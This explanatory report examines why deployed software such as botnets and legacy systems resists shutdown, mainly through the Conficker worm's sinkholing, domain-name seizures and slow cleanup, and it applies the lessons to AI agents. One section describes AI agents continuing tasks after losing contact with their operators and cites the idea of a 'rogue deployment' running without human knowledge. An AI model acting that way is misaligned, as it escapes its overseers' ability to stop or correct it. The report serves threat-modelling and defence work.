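# Why deployed software is hard to shut down, and what this means for AI agents

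## What does it mean to shut down software that is already running?

Most software stops when its owner closes it, deletes it or switches off the machine. But some criminal networks of infected computers have kept running for years after police, courts and major software companies set out to end them, and government agencies still run programs they decided long ago to retire. The people who wanted this software gone had authority, money and technical skill. The obstacles differ from case to case, and some may also apply to AI agents, a newer kind of software that can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

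The fullest public record of attempts to shut down running software concerns botnets. A botnet is a network of computers infected with the same malicious software and controlled by someone other than their owners. The owners typically don't know this (Shirazi, 2015, *Botnet Takedown Initiatives*). The person in control is the operator, a term used here for anyone who gives running software its instructions, lawfully or not. Those instructions reach the infected machines through the command channel. In the simplest design, the channel is one server that every infected machine contacts periodically for instructions.

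In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities moved against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, the operators had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and wifi routers, and sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood victims' servers with traffic. American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers. A coordinated action like this, which cuts a botnet off from its operator, is called a takedown. The devices were in homes and offices around the world, and the announcement describes no attempt to remove the software from them.

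### Four things that "shut down" can mean

In an invented example, a program is running on 1,000 machines owned by 300 people. It got in through a flaw in widely used software, and its operator sends it instructions from a single server.

One of the 300 finds her laptop slow and ends the process, which stops one running copy. The program's file is still on her disk, and the program will start again when the laptop restarts. The other 999 copies are still running.

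Suppose instead that the police seize the server. This cuts the copies off from their operator, but all 1,000 are still running. They either wait for instructions or keep carrying out the last ones they received. If the operator finds another way to reach the machines, he regains control of all the copies.

Or suppose that the owners, all 300 of them, delete the program's file over one weekend. Removing unwanted software from the machines that hold it is called cleanup, and this one is perfect. But the server is still up and the flaw is still open, so on Monday the operator starts infecting the same machines again. (Even stopping and removing can come apart. On many systems a program already loaded into memory keeps running after its file has gone, until someone restarts the machine.)

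The remaining step is to keep the program from returning. The maker of the flawed software publishes a fix, and all 300 owners install it. The program can no longer use that flaw to get into any machine, but the 1,000 copies already inside keep running and accepting commands.

The four also differ in how many people have to act. One court order may be enough for the server, but cleanup and repair each need 300 separate decisions, most of them by people who have noticed nothing wrong.

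Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, gives two conditions for a botnet's survival: its computers stay infected, and they can still reach a server that instructs them. Cleanup targets the first condition and a takedown targets the second. Operations often achieve only one of these. In March 2022 the FBI removed malicious software from the firewall devices that Russian military intelligence was using as the command channel of a botnet called Cyclops Blink. This cut off thousands of infected devices from their operator, but according to the Justice Department, the FBI had no contact with those devices. Their owners still had to clean and repair them. Free tools for doing so had been available since 23 February, but most of the originally infected devices were still infected in mid-March.

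Removing malicious software and fixing the flaws that let it in are separate tasks, as a break-in at Microsoft's customers had shown a year earlier. Hacking groups had used flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to plant web shells, small scripts that let an outsider administer a machine remotely. Microsoft published a fix, and Dark Reading's *FBI Operation Remotely Removes Web Shells From Exchange Servers* reports that 92% of Exchange servers worldwide had it by 24 March 2021. The fix did not remove existing web shells, and hundreds remained on American machines at the end of the month. The FBI then got a court's permission to send a command through one group's remaining shells that made each server delete its shell. The Justice Department pointed out that the operation did not fix the flaws or look for other malicious software that the hackers might have left.

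Prevention can also be temporary. When the US government disconnected home and small-office routers from a Chinese state-backed network called the KV Botnet, it added settings to prevent reinfection. The Justice Department said owners could undo those settings by restarting their routers.

### Three situations

A botnet's operator resists a shutdown. He sees what the defenders have done and changes his methods. The Justice Department disrupted the VPNFilter botnet in 2018, and its apparent successor, Cyclops Blink, seems to have emerged by June 2019. When the operator resists, preventing a return is usually the hardest of the four.

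A legacy system is an old system still in use because an organisation depends on it. The standard example is the old systems that US federal agencies keep running despite plans to replace them. Nobody is hiding the software or resisting its shutdown. The owner has the passwords, the legal right and physical access to the machine, so all four kinds of shutdown are technically possible. The owner declines even the first because services that depend on the software, such as pension payments, would stop too.

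In the remaining case, nobody is in charge of the copies. The operator has been arrested or has lost interest, and the machines' owners do not know the software is there. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) that first appeared in 2008. They found it on nearly a million machines six years after defenders had cut it off and long after its creators had abandoned it. Nobody defended or needed those copies, but they remained because someone had to act on each machine to remove them, and for most machines nobody did.

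Software's situation can change, as Conficker's did when its creators gave up, and remedies for one situation don't carry over to another. Arresting the operator does little against a botnet that has lost its operator, and no arrest or court order will give an agency a working replacement for its payroll system.

### The parts of the internet involved

Every device that communicates over the internet uses a numeric IP address. People mostly use domain names, such as example.com, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into IP addresses. Botnet operators, like other users, prefer domain names because they can point a name at a new server if the old one goes away.

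*The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), published by ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, describes the parties involved in registering a name. The registrant buys the name from a retailer called a registrar, and ICANN has accredited more than two thousand of these. Each ending, such as .com, has a registry that keeps the master database and publishes the information other computers need to find the name. Country endings such as .uk have their own operators, many of them outside ICANN's contracts.

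Registries and registrars therefore have some power over a command channel that relies on names. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Effects of Actions at the DNS Level* (2020) lists five things they can do:

- Lock the name, which freezes its registration but leaves it working.
- Put it on hold. The name stops working, though the server behind it is still reachable at its numeric address.
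- Redirect it to a different server. If defenders run that server and use it to receive infected computers in place of the operator's, it is a sinkhole, and its logs show which addresses the infected machines are calling from.
- Transfer it to another registrar, which can keep it out of the operator's hands.
- Delete it, after which anyone may register it again, the operator included.

None of the five changes a program on an infected machine, and they may not even take a website offline. SSAC (2021), a report on domain name abuse by ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, points out that a site may still exist after its name stops working, and that a new name can make it available again. The report suggested 48 to 96 hours as a reasonable time for dealing with a complaint. Seven committee members dissented, arguing that many names used for botnet command are active for only 24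 hours. If so, an operator could have finished with a name before its suspension was due.

A hosting company rents out servers and space on them, so it can switch off a machine, while a registrar can only make the machine harder to find. An internet service provider (ISP) connects homes and offices to the internet. ISPs are important for cleanup because they are often the only ones who can tell which customer was using a given address at a given time. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI deleted malicious software called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, whose owners were typically unaware of it. The Justice Department notified the owners through their ISPs.

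A security patch fixes a flaw in a program. The program's maker writes the patch, but it protects a machine only after a person or an automatic update installs it. Makers also stop writing patches for old products, which are then called "end-of-life." Most of the routers in the KV Botnet were end-of-life, according to OCCRP's *US: China's Hackers Hijack Small Routers to Reach Big Targets*, so their owners had no new patches to install.

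### AI models and AI agents

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which its developer produces by training and stores in a file. The file does nothing until a computer runs the model, but anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models.

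An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and acts on the model's outputs through tools and accounts. The program sends the model a task and a description of the current situation, and the model returns a next step, such as running a command or sending an email. The program carries out the step, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the process until the task is done or something interrupts it.

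"One copy" of an agent is therefore hard to define. The looping program may be on one company's machine, the model in another company's data centre, and the agent's email account at a third. Ending the program stops that agent, but the model keeps serving everyone else. Deleting one set of downloaded weights does not affect other downloads. Who can access each part depends on how the agent is hosted.

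Cutting off an AI agent's operator may also achieve less than cutting off a botnet's. An infected computer that loses its command channel usually stops getting new instructions. An agent that already has a task gets its next step from the model, so it may continue without further contact from its operator. The extreme case is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, calls this a "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

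### How persistence is measured

The most direct measure is the number of live copies over time. For botnets, this number usually comes from sinkholes, and it is easy to misread because sinkholes log IP addresses rather than machines. Asghari and colleagues found 223 million distinct addresses in the Conficker logs for 2009 alone, though the worm had infected only some millions of computers. Many ISPs change their customers' addresses at intervals. In Germany this typically happened every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber might keep the same address for months, so a week's count of addresses greatly overstated infections in Germany. The count is too low when many machines share one address, which is why the researchers left India out. They instead counted the distinct addresses seen in an average hour. This understates the total because it misses machines that are switched off or silent,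 but it misses them fairly consistently, so it can still show the trend, which is what matters for persistence. A single figure, like the three million devices of March 2026, measures a botnet's size but not how long it will last.

Whether a takedown looks successful can also depend on what is counted. Shirazi proposes judging takedowns by the improvement they bring, such as less spam or fewer infected machines. These two measures can give different results, because cutting the command channel may end the spam overnight while every machine stays infected.

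Another measure is how long an operator takes to return. In March 2010 the internet provider AS Troyak, which researchers suspected of helping to spread malicious software, lost its connection to the rest of the internet. *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect* (Robertson, 2010) reported that the provider was back in less than a day and that criminals were reconnecting to their infected machines. Sandworm, the Russian group behind VPNFilter, returned with a new botnet the year after VPNFilter was disrupted. The delay alone doesn't show that the first operators recovered machines they had lost, while Sandworm had to infect devices with new malware. For an operator who has not come back, the measure gives only a minimum, which is the time elapsed so far.

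Neither measure suits a legacy system, which may exist as a single copy that its original operator still runs. The natural measure for such a system is the number of years it has run past its planned end. A payroll system due for retirement in 2015 and still running in 2026 is eleven years over. The planned end may be unclear, because an organisation can postpone its own deadline several times and the manufacturer may have stopped supplying patches on another date. Counting from the latest deadline will make almost any system look nearly on schedule.

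## How was Conficker cut off from its operator?

Conficker infected millions of Windows computers. From early 2009, an informal group of companies and researchers kept the operator from reaching most of them. The group targeted the domain names where the infected computers looked for instructions, and did not touch the computers themselves.

### How a sinkhole works

If a botnet's operator writes one server's domain name into the software, any researcher who captures a copy can read the name and ask the registrar to suspend it. Listing more names only delays this. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, botnets had until recently relied on a few dozen fixed names, and defenders had become better at blocking them.

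Conficker used a domain generation algorithm, a procedure that produces a new list of random-looking domain names every day. The operator can run the same procedure in advance, register one or two of the next day's names, and put a server behind them. When the infected machines try the names on that day's list, the registered ones connect them to the operator's server.

Once defenders have worked out from a captured copy how the malware generates its domain names, they can run the same procedure. They calculate the lists for the coming weeks and register the names before the operator does, or persuade the registry to withhold them from sale. Then they point the names at a sinkhole, a server the defenders control. When an infected machine tries that day's list, it reaches the sinkhole, which records the machine's address and sends it no instructions. The defenders can pass the address to the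 owner's internet provider.

The operator needs only one working name, while the defenders have to hold all of them, every day.

Even if defenders held every domain name Conficker contacted, they could count and locate the infected machines but not order them to remove the worm. As Piscitello explains, the worm accepts new code only if the code carries a valid cryptographic signature, and presumably only the worm's author had the key for making one.

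So the worm stayed on the machines it had infected. It had switched off their automatic Windows updates and security tools, and a sinkhole does not switch them back on. Conficker could also keep spreading despite the sinkhole, because it needed no instructions to do so. In May 2009, when the defenders controlled the domain names, the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for the second time.

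### From the patch to the working group

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that Conficker used. The company normally released patches on the second Tuesday of the month, but it released this one early because the flaw let a program spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything, and attack code was already circulating.

Conficker appeared four weeks later, on 21 November. SRI International, a research institute, runs a system that records attempts to break into unused internet addresses. For most of 20 November, it logged about 3,000 infected computers an hour, which was roughly the usual background. By nine the next morning, it was logging 115,000 an hour. Qualys, a security firm, estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, which left them open to attack.

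The first version, Conficker A, generated 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains (.com, .net, .org, .info and .biz). Conficker B followed on 29 December with its own list of 250 names a day, under the same five top-level domains plus .cn, .ws and .cc. Blocking both versions therefore meant dealing with 500 names a day.

Defenders had tried registering a botnet's domain names first shortly before, on a smaller scale. In November 2008 Srizbi, a botnet that was then one of the world's largest sources of spam, lost its control servers when the company hosting them went offline. The security firm FireEye worked out which domain names the infected machines would try next and registered them before Srizbi's operators could. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford the names. The operators then regained control of the botnet.

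Early in the defence against Conficker, a small company called Support Intelligence was registering about 500 domain names a day at its own expense. Other firms began to contribute, but they could not foresee an end to the expense. Microsoft's account in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* put the cost at thousands of dollars a day. Piscitello writes that the people involved recognised that the method was "fundamentally unsustainable" and thought it placed an unreasonable burden on one individual. On 28 January 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the fees.

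Six days later, at a meeting in Atlanta, the group switched from buying names to having registries block them. ICANN's managers, the FBI, security researchers and the companies that ran the registries attended. Three of those companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, managed all five of the original top-level domains. A registry can block a name in its own database, so nobody has to buy it at the retail price. ICANN waived the fees its contracts required, which it said nobody had asked it to do before. The Chinese registry also agreed to block its share of the names, sooner than the group had expected.

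Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's creators. By then the group, later known as the Conficker Working Group, held every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

### Fifty thousand names a day

The operator responded with a new version, Conficker C. From 1 April 2009, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 to 116 top-level domains (counts vary), most of them belonging to individual countries. If registering 500 names cost thousands of dollars a day at retail, registering 50,000 would have cost hundreds of thousands.

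Published accounts disagree about when the 50,000-name version of Conficker appeared, partly because researchers labeled the versions differently. In mid-February, researchers found a smaller revision of Conficker B, which SRI called B++ and Microsoft called C. SRI and most of the working group used C for the 50,000-name version, which Microsoft called D. The Rendon Group dates the 50,000-name version to late February in its narrative but to 4 March in its table of versions. Microsoft's account on CircleID also gives 4 March. Piscitello's table gives 20 February, but he also says Microsoft received reports of a "C" variant that day, so he has probably treated the two versions as one. Most likely, the small revision appeared in mid-February and the large one between late February and 4 March.

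In his introduction, Piscitello also dates the worm's first appearance to October 2008, the month the patch came out, but his table and the Rendon Group's both give 21 November.

The group had less than a month to persuade more than 100 registries to cooperate. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the national registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details for them were wrong. National registries are bound by their own countries' laws, and ICANN could only ask them to help. Some refused to act without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The Rendon Group reports that the vast majority cooperated, but that a few said their national rules forbade it. Microsoft's claim that all 110 were cooperating by 1 April is therefore probably overstated.

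Each registry also had to check whether any of the generated names already belonged to someone. Southwest Airlines owned one of the names for 13 March, and millions of infected machines were due to contact that name that day. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes. In a few other cases the group shut down legitimate sites by mistake and had to restore them.

Meanwhile, the group made errors with the older and much shorter lists. The operator could move machines from Conficker A or B to Conficker C if it reached them before April. Some had already moved on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register names it should have held, and more machines followed. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one passage and three in another. It attributes them mostly to human error, including mistakes in compiling the lists, because the volunteers had little time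 to check each other's work. Nearly a million computers moved to Conficker C. "We've lost the battle from a/b to c," one member wrote on 19 March, although later analysis showed that most of the botnet had not moved to C.

OpenDNS, a service that looks up domain names for its users, provided some protection against such gaps. The security company Kaspersky Lab calculated a year's worth of names for it, and OpenDNS pointed them all at the sinkholes. An infected machine that used OpenDNS could not reach the operator even through a name he had managed to register, but other machines had no such safeguard.

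On 1 April the group held the domain names and nothing happened. But Conficker C also had a peer-to-peer channel, through which infected machines could pass updates to one another without using any domain name. About a week later, while the group was still blocking the names, the operator used this channel to send Conficker C machines an update. It installed a spam program and fake antivirus software that tried to frighten the machines' owners into paying for it. The update was the operator's last known action, and it removed itself in early May.

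### What the working group thought of its work

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members, and nearly all said the main success was that the operator had not regained control of the botnet. The main failure was cleanup. At least five million computers were still infected, and members who had counted cleanup among the goals called it an "absolute failure" or "barely even touched." Some thought cleaning every computer had never been realistic, while others regretted not starting sooner. One recalled that in February the group had expected to "patch our way out of the problem," with the blocking needed only until patches and antivirus tools reached everyone.

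These are the members' own judgements of their work, and they reviewed the draft before publication. The records support their account of the blocking, but it is harder to say whether the blocking prevented an attack, because nobody knows what the operator intended. In April 2009 he could still reach several hundred thousand machines, perhaps a million, and he used them for an ordinary fraud. He may have had nothing worse in mind, or the attention may have frightened him off. The Rendon Group remarks that he did not seem to have tried his hardest, and several interviewees believed that a determined operator would have found a gap in the registrations. Conficker therefore shows that defenders can keep a very large botnet from an operator who makes a moderate effort to recover it, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so when the operator persists.

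The defence depended on volunteers because no organisation was responsible for blocking Conficker. Microsoft could write the patch, but it had no control over domain names. The registries controlled the names but didn't know which ones to block until researchers had analysed the worm. ICANN had contracts with the registries for endings such as .com, and at least a point of contact with the national ones. No government agency brought these parties together. One member described the US government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge," which was a little unfair, since the government funded SRI's analysis of the worm.

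Many of the volunteers had full-time jobs and did this work on nights and weekends. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one interviewee said, "because they'd quit." The members suggested that later groups hire two or three people to keep track of the daily tasks.

They also advised preparing for a long effort. The group first discussed how it would end in February 2009 and never settled the question. One member said nobody had started a piece of technical work that needed at least six months, because nobody expected the group to last that long. Others had worn themselves out. Another member thought Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details, had grown so large because "we were all working on Conficker."

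Defenders have to maintain a sinkhole of this kind indefinitely, whereas police only need to seize a server once. A domain generation algorithm keeps producing names as long as infected machines run it, and Conficker C's produced about 18 million a year. Asghari and colleagues found that close to a million machines still had the worm six years later. If the defenders had stopped at any point in those years, the operator could have registered the next day's names.

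Nearly all the national registries agreed, with varying enthusiasm, to keep blocking Conficker's domain names until the end of 2009, but some later said they would stop blocking Conficker C's. ICANN had waived its fees, but the registries still had to pay the staff who blocked the names and investigated collisions. Piscitello concluded that blocking at the registries does not scale, because an operator can lengthen the list of names far more easily than defenders can keep up with it. Even so, Senki's undated archive, *Conficker Working Group*, describes the core team as still maintaining the list and sinkholing the names.

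### What happens to seized names

Defenders who seize a domain name also have to keep control of it. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of what happens to seized names. The researchers started with about 1.07 million suspicious domains, taken from eight public blacklists and from lists of names that had pointed to known sinkholes. They traced each name's history through six years of passive DNS data, a record of the answers that computers received when they looked names up. A name on hold gives no answer, so the researchers searched old registration records for those names. They identified 625,692 seized names, almost all sinkholed, and 19 sinkhole operators, including the FBI, Microsoft and several registrars.

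Defenders had taken about 64% of the sinkholed names before anyone had used them. Nearly all of these were generated names like Conficker's.

Seized domain names stayed seized for two years on average. Microsoft kept its names for about three years and registrars kept theirs for about one, and no industry rule specified how long was enough. These durations are rough because passive DNS data include a name only if someone looks it up. The researchers then checked with a registrar twice a week from October 2017 to May 2018 to see which names were for sale. They found that 56% of the names seized over the six years were for sale again. So were 14% of those seized in the previous ten months, even though many of the machines that had used them were probably still infected.

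A lapsed domain registration matters more when the name is fixed, because infected machines may keep trying it for years. A generated name that appeared on only one day's list is probably of little use to an operator afterwards, since the machines have moved on to other names. About half of the released names were generated.

Proven cases of criminals reusing a seized name were rare. Alowaisheq and colleagues looked for names that had been active between two seizures and found 133 candidates, 28 of which had archived web pages. They could confirm malicious reuse of only two. Defenders seized one, which belonged to an illegal pharmacy, three times. The FBI seized the other, which belonged to a hacking group, in 2012, and people claiming to be the same group later bought it back. Neither name belonged to a botnet's command channel, but command channels don't need public web pages, so a search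 of archived pages could easily miss them, and the true number of reused names could be much higher.

The study's most worrying case involves the Conficker Working Group itself. The group sinkholed a domain name by assigning it to name servers, which direct other computers to a name's address. These servers had their own domain names, cwgsh.com, cwgsh.net and cwgsh.org, and all three registrations expired on 26 February 2011, the month after the Rendon Group's history came out. About 212,000 Conficker names had once depended on those servers, and 88,392 still did.

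Other people then bought the three names, the first of them in May 2011, and gained control over where the Conficker names led. The .ws registry moved its names to working sinkholes after several months. The .org registry acted after about a month, but it replaced only one of the three expired servers in its records, which had no effect. Nobody corrected the .info names, and 29,677 of them still pointed to the expired servers in July 2018, when the researchers reported the problem to the registry.

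It is unclear what the buyers did with the traffic. One of them used an address at Stony Brook University in New York and may have been a researcher. The worm's signature check should have stopped a stranger from taking control of the infected machines. But the buyers could see which machines were contacting them, and the Rendon Group had warned that such data could give criminals a list of targets.

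The FBI had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It seized the domain carders.org in 2012 and managed it through an account with a cloud provider. The account later closed, but the registry's records still pointed to it, so the researchers were able to take over the domain. After they reported the problem, the .org registry put the domain on hold in October 2018.

In both cases, defenders had gained control of the domain name and then lost track of it during routine administration. Alowaisheq and colleagues recommend monitoring the traffic to a botnet's seized domains and releasing them only once malicious traffic stops. They also recommend that registries permanently withhold the worst domains. Under the first recommendation, a sinkhole's closing date depends on the cleanup of infected machines, which the sinkhole's operator has little control over.

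### Who pays for sinkholes now

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that helped found the Conficker Working Group and set up its first mailing list, now does much of this work. It sinkholes hundreds of botnets, according to Shadowserver (2026), and sends free daily reports to the organisations whose networks contain infected machines. It also runs a registrar to hold malicious domain names. In *The Registrar of Last Resort*, a 2016 presentation, Addis gave the example of CryptoLocker, which locked victims' files for ransom and generated 1,000 possible names a day under seven top-level domains. By 2025 the registrar was quarantining millions of names.

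A permanent registrar solves part of the problem that the Conficker volunteers faced, because someone now has the job of renewing the names, but the registrar needs funding. Shadowserver's *Alliance Funding Flyer 2025* (2025) puts the foundation's running costs at $400,000 a month. This covers everything the foundation does, including scanning the internet for vulnerable devices, and the flyer gives no separate figure for sinkholes. Fewer than 1% of the more than 9,000 organisations that receive Shadowserver's reports contribute any money.

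The likely reason is that an organisation gets Shadowserver's reports, and benefits from the botnet staying cut off, whether it pays or not. Until October 2022 Shadowserver was funded entirely by sponsorships, grants, donations, project payments and optional invoices, according to its *Become a Partner* page. Some of the money came from governments. Britain's foreign ministry, for instance, funded better service for countries in Africa and the Indo-Pacific, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. The foundation then started an alliance of paying partners, whose fees help to cover staff, scanning and the monitoring of sinkholes. It is still looking for more partners.

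Shadowserver's paying partners get some influence over which sinkholes take priority, and they may not favour an old botnet that no longer affects them. Shadowserver also keeps taking on new botnets. In September 2026 the US Justice Department named it as a partner in an operation against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, in an announcement reproduced in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*.

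## Why did infected computers stay infected for years?

The sinkholes that kept Conficker's operator out also logged most of the infected machines that tried to reach him. Asghari and colleagues used those logs to measure how fast the infections disappeared and whether national cleanup campaigns helped. Conficker suits this purpose better than most botnets, because usually an operator infects new machines while defenders clean old ones, and the total reflects only the balance between them. Conficker's operator had given up, and Microsoft had released all the patches by early 2009. Once the worm stopped growing, a falling total mostly meant that people were cleaning, upgrading or throwing away infected machines.

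### How fast the infections disappeared

The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014. The researchers chose 62 countries, including most rich ones and others with many infected machines. For each country, they divided the average hourly count of addresses by the number of broadband subscribers, to compare large countries with small ones. Sinkholes sometimes broke down, once for several weeks, and in the logs a breakdown looks like many machines being cleaned at once, so the researchers also discarded the 10% of weekly figures that differed most from those of the surrounding two months.

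Conficker infections followed much the same pattern everywhere: rapid growth, a plateau and a long decline. Most countries peaked around the end of 2010, and the researchers think this was because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. Neither the patch nor the first arrests connected with Conficker explain the timing, since the patch was already two years old and the arrests came only in mid-2011.

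They described each country's curve with two formulas, one for the weeks before the peak and one for the weeks after it:

Before: infections(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

After: infections(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − T))

The first is logistic growth, which starts fast and slows as it approaches a ceiling, K. Its growth rate is r, and its midpoint is t₀. The second is exponential decay from a peak of H infections in week T. The decay rate, γ, is the share of the remaining infections that disappears each week. The curves fitted well, with R² between 0.95 and 1 in every country. The researchers also tried models of infectious disease, but the basic one assumes that nobody catches the disease twice, and some companies were repeatedly reinfected with Conficker.

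The median country had a decay rate of 0.009 a week. Over a year that is a fall of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%. In the slowest countries the rate was about 0.005, which gives 23% a year, and in the fastest the number of infections more than halved each year. The half-life, the time in which half the infections disappear, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by γ. For a botnet that starts its decline with a million infections, the two rates work out as follows:

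| Weekly decay rate | Fall per year | Half-life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 37% | 77 weeks | 96,000 | 9,300 |
| 0.005 | 23% | 139 weeks | 273,000 | 74,000 |

The slower rate leaves eight times as many infections after ten years. Even at the median rate, a million infections would take nearly 30 years to dwindle to one.

### Counting machines by their addresses

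Later counts of Conficker can be used to check this arithmetic, but most of them count IP addresses. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues measured how misleading such counts can be in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*. They studied Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and credit card details and, like Conficker, found its server through generated domain names. Torpig's operators had not registered all the names for the coming weeks, so the researchers registered some of them first. For ten days, the infected machines reported to the researchers' server.

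Computers infected with Torpig sent an identifier with each report, so the researchers could recognize the same infection even when its IP address changed. They counted just over 180,000 infections, which had used more than 1.2 million addresses. Counting addresses instead would have made the botnet look nearly seven times its real size.

The error in an address count grows with the length of the count, so dividing every count by seven would not correct it. In 2011, SecurityWeek estimated that four million Conficker addresses a day represented about two million PCs, or two addresses per machine. Over six weeks in late 2014, the Conficker sinkhole logged 12 million addresses when Asghari and colleagues put the number of infected machines at just under a million, or about twelve addresses per machine. Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected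 IP addresses* quoted Shadowserver's warning about its own Conficker figures that one address might not represent one infection.

The newest worldwide estimate seems to be from July 2019, when *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) put the botnet at up to 500,000 Windows machines. That is much more than the formula predicts. A million infections in September 2014 would have shrunk to about 100,000 by then at the median rate, or about 280,000 at the slower rate.

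The estimate may be too high. It is worded as an upper limit, and it may count addresses rather than computers. DomainTools, an internet security company, carried a report of more than 700,000 Conficker addresses in October 2015, and eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* put the figure at 600,000. Half a million would be a plausible next number in that series.

But the decline may also have slowed. The formula treats all of a country's infected machines as equally likely to disappear in a given week, which they surely aren't. Suppose a million machines are infected. Half belong to people who replace their computers often, and these disappear at 2% a week, while the other half disappear at 0.2%. After five years, only about 3,000 of the first half are left, but nearly 300,000 of the second. The overall rate falls over time because the remaining machines are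 increasingly the ones that nobody cleans. The same thing happens across countries, because those with slower declines hold a growing share of the remaining infections. A rate measured in the first few years will therefore tend to overestimate how quickly infections disappear in the tenth.

### Machines that are hard to clean

Factories, refineries and power stations have many machines of the slow kind. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, report that Conficker is still spreading on industrial networks 18 years after it appeared. ("OT" is operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.) Both work for Dragos, which sells security to such sites and is called in when they have problems, so their experience is weak evidence of how common infections are. They give no worldwide count, but they say that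 finding 10 to 70 different old infections at one site is not unusual.

One example is a refinery control system installed in 2003 that still runs on Windows XP. Replacing it requires certification by the vendor, which may no longer exist, as well as tests of the whole process, a long stoppage and perhaps millions of dollars. If a patch is available, the plant may be able to stop to install it only once or twice a year, and the vendor's contract may forbid the owner from changing the software at all. Conficker spreads through the same Windows file-sharing service that many of these plants use to pass data between machines, so switching the service off could leave the staff unable to see or control the process.

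Cleaning can also fail. A contractor's laptop or USB drive may reinfect a newly cleaned network that could not be patched. Carhart and Hoff describe being called in after a second or third expensive attempt. They warn that a badly planned cleanup can be more dangerous than the worm, at least in the short to medium term. Carhart's post about their paper, *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), mentions cleanups that went so wrong they nearly closed the business. One of the three options Carhart and Hoff offer owners is to leave the infection in place and formally record the decision. This is also risky, since the worm's traffic and memory use can crash ageing machines.

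Many of these machines have never appeared in a sinkhole's logs because their networks block connections to the internet, so worldwide counts tend to miss some of the longest-lived infections. Isolation can also help a worm keep spreading. In 2017 a researcher slowed WannaCry, a worm that locked files for ransom, by registering a domain name that the worm checked before doing damage. On an isolated network the check fails, and Carhart and Hoff say the worm still spreads on such networks.

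### Why some countries had more infections

By 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national anti-botnet initiatives, and Finland had a similar arrangement. Typically, a centre collected data from sinkholes and other sources, told internet providers which of their customers had infected machines, and helped those customers through a website or call centre. Asghari and colleagues expected faster cleanup in these countries but found no sign of it. When they compared infection decay rates in countries with and without initiatives, they got p = 0.54, which means that if the initiatives had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

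With so few countries on one side of the comparison, the test could easily have missed a small benefit. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the German centre opened in 2010 and its staff told the researchers that much of Germany's response to Conficker had come earlier. Still, if a programme had greatly sped up cleanup, the effect should have been visible over more than three years of decline.

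The initiatives mostly did not cover company or university networks, but this gap does not seem to explain why they failed. In 2013, home internet providers still had 82% of Germany's infections and 87% of South Korea's. The exception was the Netherlands, where the home providers' share fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so their customers' machines were getting clean faster than machines on other Dutch networks. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own cleanup programmes, which may be the reason.

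Countries differed much more in how many infections they had at the peak, from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%. Part of the difference came from how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows, mainly XP and Vista. After adjusting for that, the researchers fitted a regression on two national measures, an index of technical development (infrastructure, use and skills) and the share of software that was unlicensed:

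log(peak infections per XP or Vista user) = α + β₁ × development + β₂ × unlicensed share

The estimates were −0.78 for β₁ and 1.7 for β₂, each with a standard error of 0.27. With development held equal, a country with a high unlicensed share (one standard deviation above the average) had about 5.5 (e^1.7) times as many infections per vulnerable user as a country with a low share (one standard deviation below). With the unlicensed share held equal, a country with low development had 2.2 times as many as a country with high development. Together, the two measures accounted for 78% of the variation.

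Unlicensed software could plausibly lead to more infections, because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy. Microsoft said it would send them security fixes anyway. But a correlation across countries cannot show that the unlicensed machines were the infected ones. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software are also poorer on average, and may have older computers, fewer technicians and less antivirus software. The regression also does not show that cracking down on copying would reduce a country's infections, since a crackdown might have no effect if people kept using the same unpatched machines.

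The regression also covers only the peak. The paper concludes that these national factors influenced both the spread and the cleanup of Conficker, but the evidence for cleanup is much weaker. Countries with high peaks did not generally clean up more slowly. Belarus, for instance, had a peak well above the median and the fastest decay of all.

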